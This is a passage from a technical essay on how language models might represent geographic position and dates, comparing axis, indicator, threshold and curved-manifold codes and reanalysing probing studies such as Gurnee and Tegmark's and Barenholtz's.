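$$0.67 \times 40 + 0.33 \times 50 = 43.3°.$$

So a finite set of features can store a continuous position exactly, by blending. A blend can also result from uncertainty, as with the obscure town whose blend was part Egypt and part France. The only way to distinguish the two cases is to compare the blends with the places' true locations, which they should match if they store position.

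### Thresholds: yes/no features that store order

So far, the yes/no features have named categories. Suppose instead that the model has a feature for "north of 10°", another for "north of 20°" and so on, each with its own perpendicular direction $e_k$ of length 1. If $n(x)$ is the number of thresholds that a place exceeds, then

$$v(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n(x)} e_k, \qquad K(x,x') = \min\{n(x),\, n(x')\} .$$

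The similarity of two places is the number of thresholds that both exceed. For places at 15°, 25°, 35°, 45°, 55° and 65° the matrix is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1&1&1\\ 1&2&2&2&2&2\\ 1&2&3&3&3&3\\ 1&2&3&4&4&4\\ 1&2&3&4&5&5\\ 1&2&3&4&5&6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared distance between two places' vectors is the number of thresholds between their latitudes. Marseille exceeds four thresholds, Oslo five and Aswan two, so Marseille's vector is closer to Oslo's than to Aswan's. Oslo and Tromsø are both in Norway but have different vectors, because Tromsø exceeds six thresholds. Marseille and Paris have the same vector, because both lie between 40° and 50°.

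Every feature here is binary, and all the feature directions are perpendicular, as they are for unrelated country indicators, but the code still stores the south-to-north order of the bands. This is possible because "binary" describes only the values a feature can take, whereas order depends on the distances between categories. Engineers have long used this arrangement, which they call a "thermometer code". *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) describes a version with entries of −1 and +1, in which the similarity between two levels falls linearly with the distance between them.

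**A missing band in the middle.** Train a probe on places at 15°, 25°, 55° and 65°, leaving out everything between 30° and 50°. The regression fits a constant term $b$, which it doesn't penalise, and a weight $w_k$ for each threshold. The training places impose four conditions:

$$\begin{aligned} b + w_1 &= 15\\ b + w_1 + w_2 &= 25\\ b + w_1 + \dots + w_5 &= 55\\ b + w_1 + \dots + w_6 &= 65 \end{aligned}$$

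All the training places exceed 10°, so the constant can replace the first threshold's weight, and the shortest solution has $b = 15$ and $w_1 = 0$. The second and sixth weights must each be 10. The weights for the thresholds at 30°, 40° and 50° only have to add up to 30, because every training place exceeds either all three thresholds or none of them. Dividing the 30 equally adds the least to the squared length of the weight vector (300, compared with 900 if one threshold had all of it), so each of these weights is 10.

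A place at 35° exceeds three thresholds, so the probe outputs $15 + 0 + 10 + 10 = 35°$. For a place at 45°, it outputs 45°. Both outputs are correct, even though the probe's training data included no places in either band.

**Beyond the training range.** A place at 75° also exceeds the 70° threshold, but no training place did, so the probe gives that threshold a weight of zero. The probe's reading therefore stays at 65° all the way to the pole. At the other end, the probe gives 15° for a place at 5°.

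*Piecewise linear interpolation via kernels* (Karvonen, Santin and Wenzel, 2026) proves the general result that when the similarity of $x$ and $y$ is $\min\{x,y\}$, the minimum-norm fit joins neighbouring training points with straight lines. Each training point $x_i$ contributes a multiple of $\min\{x,x_i\}$, which is straight on both sides of $x_i$, so the sum can bend only at training points. Every term is flat past the last training point, which explains the saturation. Latitude plotted against itself is a straight line, so the probe fills a gap between training points perfectly. A quantity that curves with latitude, such as average temperature, would be fitted with straight segments.

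Threshold features can also reproduce scrambled latitudes, because the probe can give each threshold any positive or negative jump, but this requires a longer weight vector. The vector's length is 22 for the six bands in their true order and 79 if we shuffle the latitudes to 45°, 15°, 65°, 25°, 55° and 35°. The longer vector picks up more noise and incurs a larger penalty. With unrelated indicators, the length is 42 for either order. The country-level scramble should therefore lower the probe's score if the model stores order through thresholds.

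**Finer and finer thresholds.** Thresholds could be one degree apart, which would take 179 features to cover the globe, or a tenth of a degree apart. If the directions shrink with the spacing so that their total length stays fixed, the similarity approaches $\min\{x,x'\}$ in degrees. *Brownian Kernel Ladders* (2026) gives the limiting form, which represents $x$ by a function that equals 1 from 0 to $x$ and 0 elsewhere. The inner product of two such functions is the length of their overlap.

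As the model divides the scale more and more finely, the vectors approach a continuous curve. Any two stretches of this curve that don't overlap are perpendicular to each other, so it has no tangent anywhere. But at any finite resolution, the code is a list of yes/no features, so the difference between "many binary features" and "a continuous curve" depends partly on how finely the model divides the scale.

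### Curved manifolds

A model could also place latitudes along a smooth curve, so that similarity depends on the distance between two values and fades gradually:

$$K(x,x') = g\big(|x-x'|^2\big), \qquad \text{for example } \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

In a table of cosines sorted by latitude, the large entries form a strip along the diagonal, and $\ell$ sets its width. With $\ell = 20°$, places 10° apart have a cosine of 0.88. With $\ell = 2°$, their cosine is about 0.000004, so latitude bands 10° apart behave like unrelated indicators.

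*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a general theory of such codes. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. The set can be a single point (a yes/no fact), the nodes of a tree (a hierarchy), or an interval or circle (a continuous quantity). If each value has its own direction, and directions vary continuously with values, an interval becomes a curve in activation space. If cosine similarity also falls smoothly with squared distance at short range, as in the formula above, lengths along the curve are proportional to differences in the quantity.

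Modell and colleagues suggest that a model may bend the curve through many dimensions because this makes more functions of $x$ linearly readable. For vectors of fixed length, an arc in two dimensions is enough to read off $x$. Reading any polynomial in $x$ up to degree $p$ takes a curve through about $p+2$ dimensions. With such a curve, later layers could use a single weighted sum to pick out latitudes between 40° and 50°, which isn't possible with a straight axis.

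A test of the idea used the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The vectors formed a winding curve, and the years fell along it in nearly perfect order (rank correlation over 0.99), although no single straight line captured that order.

Smooth curves and threshold codes differ most at short range. Halving the gap between two nearby places halves the squared distance between their vectors under a fine threshold code, but quarters it on a smooth curve. A straight axis also gives a quarter. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats a straight axis as a special case of a manifold. It models an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds, which is the same as the usual picture of one direction per feature when every manifold is straight.

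### The five codes on one small test

The missing-band example can be run on every code, again training the probe on 15°, 25°, 55° and 65° with a constant term. The nested code here puts 15°, 25° and 35° in one continent, 45°, 55° and 65° in another, and 75° and 85° in a third that is absent from the training set. The curve has $\ell = 20°$. The last two columns give the share of variance on the first two principal components for six equally common bands from 15° to 65°.

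| Code | Reading at 35° | At 45° | At 75° | At 85° | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single axis | 35° | 45° | 75° | 85° | 100% | 0% |
| Unrelated indicators | 40° | 40° | 40° | 40° | 20% | 20% |
| Nested indicators | 27° | 53° | 40° | 40° | 50% | 12.5% |
| Thresholds | 35° | 45° | 65° | 65° | 64% | 17% |
| Smooth curve | 35° | 45° | 69° | 64° | 73% | 23% |

With unrelated indicators, the probe misses the middle bands by only 5°, less than with nested indicators, because those bands lie close to the training average. Unrelated indicators can still be recognized because the probe gives both bands the same reading. A small average error on countries missing from the training data therefore means little unless the probe also puts those countries in the right order.

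Thresholds and the smooth curve match the axis inside the training range but fail outside it. The curve's reading falls from 69° at latitude 75° to 64° at latitude 85°, because similarity to all the training places fades with distance and the prediction moves towards the average.

### What principal components can show

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted some of their probes to only the top few principal components of the activations. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than $R^2$. They took this as further evidence that the model explicitly represents space and time, since these features must account for enough variance to appear among the top dozen components.

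The result is evidence against a code that gives each country an unrelated direction. With 200 equally common countries, a dozen components of such a code would on average recover only 12/199, or 6%, of the variance in latitude. But nested indicators would also put a rough order into the first few components, because those components would separate continents before countries. Real datasets also have more places in some countries than in others, and the countries with the most places would dominate the top components even if all the country directions were unrelated.

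A large first component can also be misleading. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied quantities such as bracket depth, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. For bracket depth and table columns, more than 90% of the variance among the average activations lay on one component in the middle and later layers. For the size of numbers, the share was 40 to 62%. But in Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 was clearly different. A single yes/no feature for "outside all brackets" would produce a similarly large first component to the one an axis would produce.

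They also examined individual features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Thresholds should appear as monotonic features, which only rise or only fall as the quantity increases, while features that each cover a short stretch of a curve should peak at particular values. Of the 20 features that varied most with bracket depth in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 15 were strongly peaked and 4 were monotonic. For the size of numbers, 12 were peaked and none was monotonic.

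Neuroscientists have had the same argument about how monkeys' brains represent the number of items in a display. A 2013 simulation by Chen and Verguts, *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, shows how easily the two kinds of feature can be confused. They simulated neurons whose responses only rose or only fell with number, added noise, and assigned each neuron to the number from 1 to 5 that gave its largest response. The averaged responses looked like those of neurons tuned to particular numbers, although none of the simulated neurons were. Most of the apparent peaks were at 1 and 5, so peaks clustered at the ends of a scale are a sign that the features may be monotonic.

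### When a multi-dimensional feature splits into parts

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) proposes a formal test of whether a multidimensional feature is really a single feature. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its vectors, then divide the coordinates into two groups, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, so that the distribution of vectors meets either of two conditions.

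- It is *separable*: $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are statistically independent, so that $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$.
- It is a *mixture*: the two parts are never active together. Formally,

$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}),$$

where a fraction $w$ of inputs has $\mathbf{b}$ fixed at zero, and the remaining inputs form a distribution that doesn't overlap with the first.

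Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of places. These two axes often occur together but can be treated separately if they are independent. For real places they are only roughly independent, since a place at 10° E is much more likely to have a European latitude than a place at 50° W. Their example of a mixture is a set of yes/no features for dog breeds.

Country indicators fit the mixture case exactly. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the France coordinate and $\mathbf{b}$ all the others. French places have $\mathbf{a} = 1$ and $\mathbf{b} = 0$, all other places have $\mathbf{a} = 0$, and $w$ is the share of places in France. Removing one country at a time this way reduces the 200-dimensional feature to 200 separate yes/no features.

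The threshold code is also a mixture. It can be split at 30° into $\mathbf{a}$, which records the thresholds up to 30° that a place falls short of, and $\mathbf{b}$, which records the higher thresholds it exceeds. Places south of 30° have $\mathbf{b} = 0$, places north of it have $\mathbf{a} = 0$, and repeated splitting again leaves single yes/no features. The definition therefore covers both ordered and unordered codes. The parts of a mixture never occur together, but they may still be in geographical order.

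Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the strict conditions with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest fraction of inputs that any one direction, after a shift, maps close to zero. If 200 countries are equally common, the France direction is zero for 199 of them, so the mixture index is 0.995. For six equally common bands, unrelated indicators and thresholds both have a mixture index of 5/6.

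In practice, Engels and colleagues computed the scores on two-dimensional projections of groups of dictionary features. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th as candidates for irreducible features. All three formed circles in calendar order. The weekdays were seven separate points, but in Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" moved the activation along the circle towards the neighbouring day. A few isolated points can therefore belong to a continuous code, even if ordinary names don't produce the values in between. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical, and that the relaxed scores give a degree of reducibility that may be subjective.

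### Predictions

A model may use several codes at once. If they occupy perpendicular subspaces, their similarity matrices add, so a weak latitude axis could exist alongside strong country indicators. The table gives the predictions for each code alone, without noise. The curved manifold is a sheet covering both latitude and longitude, and "average" means the average of the training data.

| Code | Order within a country | Held-out country | Held-out continent | Variance over principal components | Similarity of neighbours |
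|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single axis for each coordinate | Correct | Correct position | Correct position | All on one component per axis | Distance between vectors proportional to distance on the map |
| Unrelated indicators | None | At the average | At the average | Spread evenly if countries are equally common | Neighbouring countries no more alike than distant ones |
| Nested indicators | Correct between familiar regions or cities, none within the smallest unit | Near the average of its continent | At the average | Continents first, then countries, then regions | High within a block, with a drop at each border |
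| Thresholds for each coordinate | Correct to the nearest threshold | Correct inside the trained range, flat beyond it | Correct inside the trained range, flat beyond it | Largest on the first component for each coordinate, with a long tail | Falls with the number of thresholds between two places |
| Curved manifold | Correct if the curve is fine enough | Nearly correct when training places surround it | Drifts towards the average far from training places | A few large components, then a rapid fall | Falls smoothly with distance, regardless of borders |

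## Tests on countries and places the probe has never seen

If a language model stores only unrelated country features, a probe trained without any Norwegian places cannot learn Norway's latitude. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of the training activations, because any other part would add to the ridge penalty without improving the fit. Norway's direction is perpendicular to all of those activations, so, apart from noise, every Norwegian place gets the same reading, which is the regression's constant term $b$. With perpendicular country features, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ and $n_c$ training places in country $c$, that constant is

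$$b = \frac{\sum_c k_c\,\mathrm{lat}_c}{\sum_c k_c}, \qquad k_c = \frac{n_c\lambda}{n_c+\lambda} .$$

Under a light penalty, $k_c$ is close to $\lambda$ for every country, so Belgium counts as much as the United States and $b$ is the plain average of the countries' mean latitudes. Under a heavy penalty, countries are weighted by their number of places. The same holds for longitude, so the probe predicts one default point, near the middle of the training data, for every place in Norway.

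Real country directions overlap slightly. Random overlaps of about 1/64 would scatter the probe's predictions for the missing countries around the default point by the six or seven degrees calculated earlier, regardless of where the countries are. A systematic shift from the default point towards the countries' true positions would be evidence that the country directions are related.

### Leaving out a country, a state or a century

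Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six of their datasets. For the world places, they trained a probe on all countries but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each country. They did the same with states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. The scores below are proximity errors, averaged over blocks. The "included" columns give the error for the same blocks under the ordinary random split.

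| Dataset | Block | 7b, included | 7b, left out | 70b, included | 70b, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
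| Headlines | Year | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubles the error for that country, while leaving out a century has little effect. The 70b model is clearly better than the 7b model on US states that were in the training data, but almost the same on states that were left out (0.188 and 0.192). The middle-sized model did best on left-out countries, with 0.156.

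Gurnee and Tegmark judged these scores clearly better than 0.5, the score for random guessing. But a sum of country features would put a missing country in the middle of the map, which is also a better guess than a random one.

To see how much better, suppose the true positions are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the probe puts a missing item at 0.5 and gets all the others right. For an item at 0.1, the guess is off by 0.4 and every prediction between 0 and 0.5 is closer, so the proximity error is 0.5. For an item at 0.4, the guess is off by 0.1 and only the predictions between 0.3 and 0.5 are closer, so the error is 0.2. The average error over the whole line is 0.375. For points spread evenly over a disc, the same calculation gives 0.29.

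For missing countries, it is fairer to compare 0.164 with about 0.29 than with 0.5. The probe still does better than the default point would, but by less than half the margin it has over 0.5. The 0.29 is only a rough guide, because it counts every country equally, while real places cluster in Europe and North America. Gurnee and Tegmark did not report how a mean guess would score on their own data, although it would have been easy to calculate.

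New York looks worse under this comparison. Its error of 0.433 is close to random guessing, and guessing the middle of a disc would give a lower error. But with only five boroughs, leaving one out moves the training mean away from that borough, so guessing the mean would do worse here than on a disc. There is little sign that the probe can place an unfamiliar borough.

The probe does much better on dates. If years of death were evenly spread, a probe that put each held-out century at the mean would have an error of about 0.375. The measured error is 0.119, which is too low for unrelated century features to produce.

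But the result doesn't require a continuous time axis. People who died in 1595 and 1605 belong to different centuries but share wars, monarchs and religious disputes. A yes/no feature such as "Tudor England" covers parts of three centuries. A probe that learns that feature's date from people who died in the 1500s can apply it to people who died in 1601. A threshold code or a smooth curve would also fill a one-century gap easily, because the training data includes people on both sides of it.

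### Right direction, wrong distance

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the predictions for each missing country beside its true location and the mean of the training data. The predictions lay in roughly the right direction from the mean, but not in the right places. Missing US states showed the same pattern. They took this as "weak evidence" that the probe extracts features the model has learned, while "memorizing the transformation from model coordinates to human coordinates".

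This pattern fits neither of the simplest codes. Unrelated country features would leave Norway at the default point, and a pure latitude axis would put it at its correct latitude. But at least two mixed codes would produce this pattern.

One is a weak axis combined with strong country features. Suppose each country's vector has a part of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, plus a part along a shared latitude axis. Let the part along the axis be $g$ times the country's latitude, measured in standard deviations from the mean. With $N$ training countries and a negligible penalty, the probe moves a missing country this fraction of the way from the default point to its true latitude:

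$$\frac{N g^2}{1 + N g^2} .$$

For $N = 200$ and $g = 0.1$, the fraction is two thirds. With a default point at 25°, the probe would place Norway at about 52° instead of 65°. The probe can fit the training latitudes through the axis or through the countries' own features, and the smallest weight vector uses some of each. Only the axis helps with a country outside the training data, so the prediction for Norway includes only the axis's share of the displacement from 25°.

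The other code has no axis. It contains yes/no features for continents as well as countries. With the nested code described earlier, nine European training countries averaging 50° and the same default of 25°, the probe puts Norway at

$$25 + \tfrac{9}{10}(50 - 25) = 47.5° .$$

Norway has again moved north and stopped short. In a plot of predicted and true centres, 47.5° and 52° would look much the same.

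The two codes give different latitudes for Portugal, whose centre is near 39.5°. The weak axis would put it at about 35°, well south of Norway, while the continent feature would put it at 47.5°, the same latitude it gave Norway. The useful test is therefore whether the probe places unseen countries in the right order within their continent. Checking only whether it places them north or south of the world mean is a poor test, because all of Europe lies north of the default point at 25°.

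The holdouts therefore do not rule out the hierarchy of yes/no features that Gurnee and Tegmark thought possible. Such features need not be geographical. A feature for German-speaking places, with a latitude learned from Germany, would put a missing Austria close to its true latitude. A feature for Spanish-speaking places could shift the prediction for a missing Argentina towards Spain and Mexico. Removing a larger block leaves the probe fewer of these shared features to learn from, and Barenholtz found that predictions for whole missing continents were worse than guessing their mean.

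### Leaving out types of place

A different worry is that a model has one latitude direction for cities and another for lakes and mountains. A probe trained on both could add the two directions together and appear to have found a single one. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out all entries of one type, such as books or films, and tested the probe on that type. They skipped types that made up most of a dataset, which would have left too little to train on. These are the proximity errors for the 70b model:

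| Dataset | Type included | Type left out |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The probes mostly still work on a type of entity they weren't trained on. Performance drops most for songs, films and books, but even there the rank correlation stays high. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the probe's dates are shifted as a group because the types are not evenly distributed over time.

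These results are good evidence against entirely separate latitude directions for each type of place. They don't show whether the shared information is a latitude axis or a sum of country features, because both would pass this test equally well. A Norwegian lake's activation contains the same "is in Norway" feature as a Norwegian town's, and the probe has already learned that feature's weight from the towns.

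### Probes with only a few components

Gurnee and Tegmark's full probes had thousands of weights for each coordinate, enough to memorise a good deal. Their probes on the top few principal components had 100 to 1,000 times fewer. They suggested that the rank correlation rose faster because the probe needs extra weights only to convert the model's own ordering into degrees or years. They also noticed that the first several components separated types of entity, which would explain why two or three components are not enough.

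The check makes memorisation through a huge number of weights less likely. It is also evidence against unrelated country features, but not against nested ones. The test places also came from countries the probe had already seen. A stricter test would both use a dozen components and leave out whole countries.

Barenholtz compressed Llama-2-7b's activations to 300 components, and $R^2$ fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 for places and for years of death. But 300 components have room for a separate direction for each of the 273 countries and territories in his test set, so a code that only identifies the country could also survive the compression.

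### The intersections of Manhattan

In all these experiments, the activation contains more than the country's name. A Norwegian town's activation may also encode a Nordic spelling, a fjord or a cold climate. A probe that places Norway fairly well without having trained on it could be using those features, even if Norway's own direction is perpendicular to every other country's. A cleaner test would fit the probe to the category directions themselves, one vector per category, and then use it to predict the positions of categories left out of the fit.

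Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, ran a test of this kind on a much simpler model, with street intersections in Manhattan as the categories. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, had trained the model from scratch on routes through a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contains, in order, a token for the origin, a token for the destination, one token for each move, such as "N" or "SW", and a token for the end of the route. The version that Beckmann and colleagues studied learned from 91 million random walks, or 4.7 billion tokens. It has 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each activation.

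The model was never given coordinates, but every move in its training data is a compass direction. Storing a map position would therefore help it more directly than it would help a model trained on ordinary prose. Vafa and colleagues concluded from the model's routes that it had not learned a coherent street map. Beckmann and colleagues disagree, arguing partly from interventions that the map is sound but the model sometimes loses track of its position.

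Beckmann and colleagues computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations recorded when a route was at that intersection and subtracting the average over all intersections. These averages work well as indicator features. At layer 18, the average closest to the current activation belongs to the right intersection 99.7% of the time.

They then fitted a ridge regression from these directions to latitude and longitude on 80% of the intersections and tested it on the other 20%. If the directions had been perpendicular, the regression would have predicted the default point for every test intersection, and $R^2$ would have been about zero. At layer 6, $R^2$ was 0.988 for both coordinates, and the typical error was about 11% of the standard deviation of the true positions.

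Directions can therefore be nearly orthogonal and still contain a map. At layer 18, the average absolute cosine between two intersection directions is 0.073, compared with 0.020 for random directions. Even 0.073 would usually count as nearly orthogonal, but a probe adds up thousands of overlaps, and small ones are enough if they follow the map. In the formula for a weak axis, $g = 0.1$ gives two typical categories a cosine of only about 0.01, yet the probe recovers two thirds of a missing country's displacement with 200 training countries, and 97% with about 3,600 training intersections. The 97% is a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the rest of each vector is perpendicular to all the others, which is impossible for 3,600 intersections in 1,600 dimensions.

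Location isn't the main reason intersections are similar, either. For 91% of them, the direction is closer to the average for intersections with the same set of legal moves than to the average for any other set. Among pairs with the same legal moves, the average cosine is 0.290 for the geographically closest fifth and 0.213 for the most distant fifth. This modest difference comes from a later layer than the best coordinate readout, but it shows that pairwise similarities can look mostly non-geographical even when they partly reflect location.

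Beckmann and colleagues chose the test intersections at random, so almost every one had close neighbours in the training set. A probe could therefore do well if each intersection's direction resembled those of intersections a few blocks away, even if no axis ran the length of the island. The test rules out perpendicular categories, but not a threshold code or a curved sheet. Leaving out everything north of 110th Street would be more like leaving out a country, and would show whether the relationship extends beyond the streets in the training set.

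The other limit is that the regression could recover about half the variance in position from a model that had learned nothing from the routes. As a control, they repeated the regression on a model with the same architecture and random weights, and it scored 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude.

The averaging is a likely reason. In the training data, a random walk typically starts about nine moves from its destination, so the routes through an intersection tend to have origins and destinations nearby. Even an untrained network mixes the vectors of the origin and destination tokens into later activations. Neighbouring intersections share many of the same origins and destinations, so averaging over many routes gives them similar vectors. If this is right, some of the similarity comes from the inputs and how the researchers constructed the directions, and that part is not evidence of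 a learned map.

The trained model's 0.988 should therefore be compared with about 0.5 rather than with zero. Training still reduced the unexplained variance from roughly half to 1.2%, a factor of about 40. In Vafa and colleagues' untrained baseline, a linear probe named the current intersection correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 99% for the model trained on random walks. A readout can thus recover a rough position from averaged activations even when the network's activations barely distinguish one intersection from another.

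### When a new category arrives

A probe that sums known categories will still output an ordinary-looking latitude for a place in a category it has never seen, and nothing will show that the number is a default. Researchers who tested the probe only on a random split would not learn that it fails on such places.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, produced a similar failure under controlled conditions. He trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometry problem involving 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two of them. The model saw only ID numbers and answers, never coordinates. He then trained it further to add Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean.

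A linear probe trained on 4,000 of the real cities accurately located other real cities. Its errors on the new cities of Atlantis were nearly ten times as large when the problems that introduced those cities included distance problems as when they did not. Park found that, with distance problems included, the new cities' activations lay away from the surface that the real cities occupied, so the larger errors arose because the model had not added the new cities to its existing map rather than because it represented location as a sum of category features. When Park included Atlantis in the original training, the probe placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their ocean location did not cause the errors.

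## How much position remains once the country or century is known

Holding out a country shows what a probe can do without that country's data. The opposite test supplies the country and measures how much of a place's position is left to explain. Barenholtz ran this test in the October 2026 version of his paper, and it is the most direct evidence so far on whether a language model stores more about a place than its country.

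He used the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, kept their training and test split, and recorded new activations from Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. He chose each model's layer by comparing probes on a subset of the training names. For comparison, he used GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word one fixed vector based on how often it appears near other words. All scores come from the 6,690 test places and 7,316 test figures whose names GloVe covers.

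### A predictor given only the country

Barenholtz's benchmark is an "oracle" that receives a place's true country and outputs the average coordinates of the training places in that country. Its $R^2$ is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, the most that any sum of country features can reach. An oracle given the century in which a person died has an $R^2$ of 1.00 after rounding, because 99.6% of the variance in years of death is between centuries.

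| Source of the prediction | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation | $R^2$, year of death | Within-century correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| True country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | none | 1.00 | none |

The probe on Llama-2-7B does worse than a predictor with no information about where in a country a place lies. For years of death, predicting from just three eras (before 500, 500 to 1400, and after 1400) would give an $R^2$ of 0.80, slightly above the probe's 0.78. High accuracy in predicting location or year of death is therefore not evidence of anything finer than categories.

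The within-country correlation measures how well a probe recovers the relative positions of places within a country. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted latitudes, then correlated the remainders across all places. A probe that put Tromsø north of Oslo and Paris north of Marseille would score well even if it put all of Norway in the wrong place. Llama-2-7B scores 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, which is weak but clearly better than GloVe.

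Barenholtz then replaced each prediction with the average prediction for that place's true country. This discarded all ordering within countries but raised Llama-2's $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude. Replacing each predicted year of death with the average prediction for the person's true century raised $R^2$ from 0.78 to 0.94. The latitude figures imply that the predictions within a country are spread about 1.5 times as widely as the places themselves, and most of that spread is error.

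$R^2$ is a poor way to detect order within countries because only 4% of the variance in latitude lies there. A within-country correlation of 0.35 can add at most $0.35^2 \times 0.04$, or about 0.005, to $R^2$.

### What a noisy axis would score

The low correlations look like evidence against a continuous axis, but noise would lower them too. Suppose the probe really does read an axis, with random error that is unrelated to the true value and equally large in every group. Scale the true values to have a variance of 1, and call the variance of the error $s$. The best $R^2$ is then $1/(1+s)$, so the measured $R^2$ tells us how noisy the axis would have to be:

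$$s = \frac{1-R^2}{R^2}, \qquad r_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\eta^2}{(1-\eta^2)+s}} .$$

The second formula gives the correlation that such an axis would leave inside groups. Putting Barenholtz's figures into it gives these expected values:

| Source | Latitude, expected / measured | Longitude, expected / measured | Year of death, expected / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
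| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

For years of death, the measured correlations are almost exactly what a noisy time axis would produce. Barenholtz correctly concluded that no representation orders historical figures meaningfully within centuries, but this isn't evidence against an axis. Llama-2's median error is 95 years, so it often misses the century and can't be expected to order people who died in 1620 and 1650. The match doesn't establish an axis either, because features for particular reigns or wars would also produce a faint order within centuries.

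For places, every measured correlation is lower than its expected value. Some of the information that lets the probe separate countries therefore doesn't help it order places within them, as one would expect of country features. If part of the error shifts whole countries at once, the error within countries is smaller than the formula assumes, and the true shortfall is larger.

### Subtracting each country's average activation

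Barenholtz next tried to remove the country from the activations themselves. He represented each place's country with a one-hot code, a list with a 1 for that country and a 0 for every other. He fitted a ridge regression to predict the activation from this code, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new latitude probe on what was left.

The best guess at an activation, given only the country, is the country's average activation. Apart from a slight shrinkage from the ridge penalty, the procedure therefore replaces each activation $h$ with

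$$h' = h - \bar h_{c},$$

where $\bar h_c$ is the average over training places in country $c$. The subtraction took out a fifth to a quarter of the activations' variance for places. For figures, removing the century took out less than 4%.

| Llama-2-7B | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation | $R^2$, year of death | Within-century correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
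| Country or century removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The collapse in $R^2$ seems to show that the map consisted of country facts. It would have happened with a perfect latitude axis too. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at an item's category exactly when every category has the same average activation. A linear probe's average output for a country is its output for that country's average activation. Once those averages are equal, the probe must give Norway and Kenya the same average latitude. It can explain none of the variance between countries, so

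$$R^2 \le 1-\eta^2,$$

which is 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude and 0.004 for year of death.

If the activations for the eight cities in the earlier example contained only true latitude along one direction, the probe would read about −5° for Oslo, +5° for Tromsø, −3° for Aswan and +3° for Cairo after the subtraction. The axis would be intact and would still order the cities within each country perfectly, but the probe's $R^2$ would fall from 1 to 0.024. For Llama-2, a within-country correlation of 0.55 implies an $R^2$ of about $0.55^2 \times 0.04 = 0.012$, and Barenholtz measured 0.01. The fall in $R^2$ follows arithmetically from the subtraction, so it isn't evidence for either code.

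The within-country correlation is the informative number, and it rose. The reason lies in the ridge formula, where the true latitudes $y$ enter only through the product $A^\top y$. After the subtraction, each country's activations sum to zero, so adding a constant to all of Norway's latitudes changes nothing:

$$A'^\top y = A'^\top (y - \bar y_c).$$

The new probe is therefore fitted only to differences within countries, while the original was fitted mainly to differences between countries, which make up 96% of the variance.

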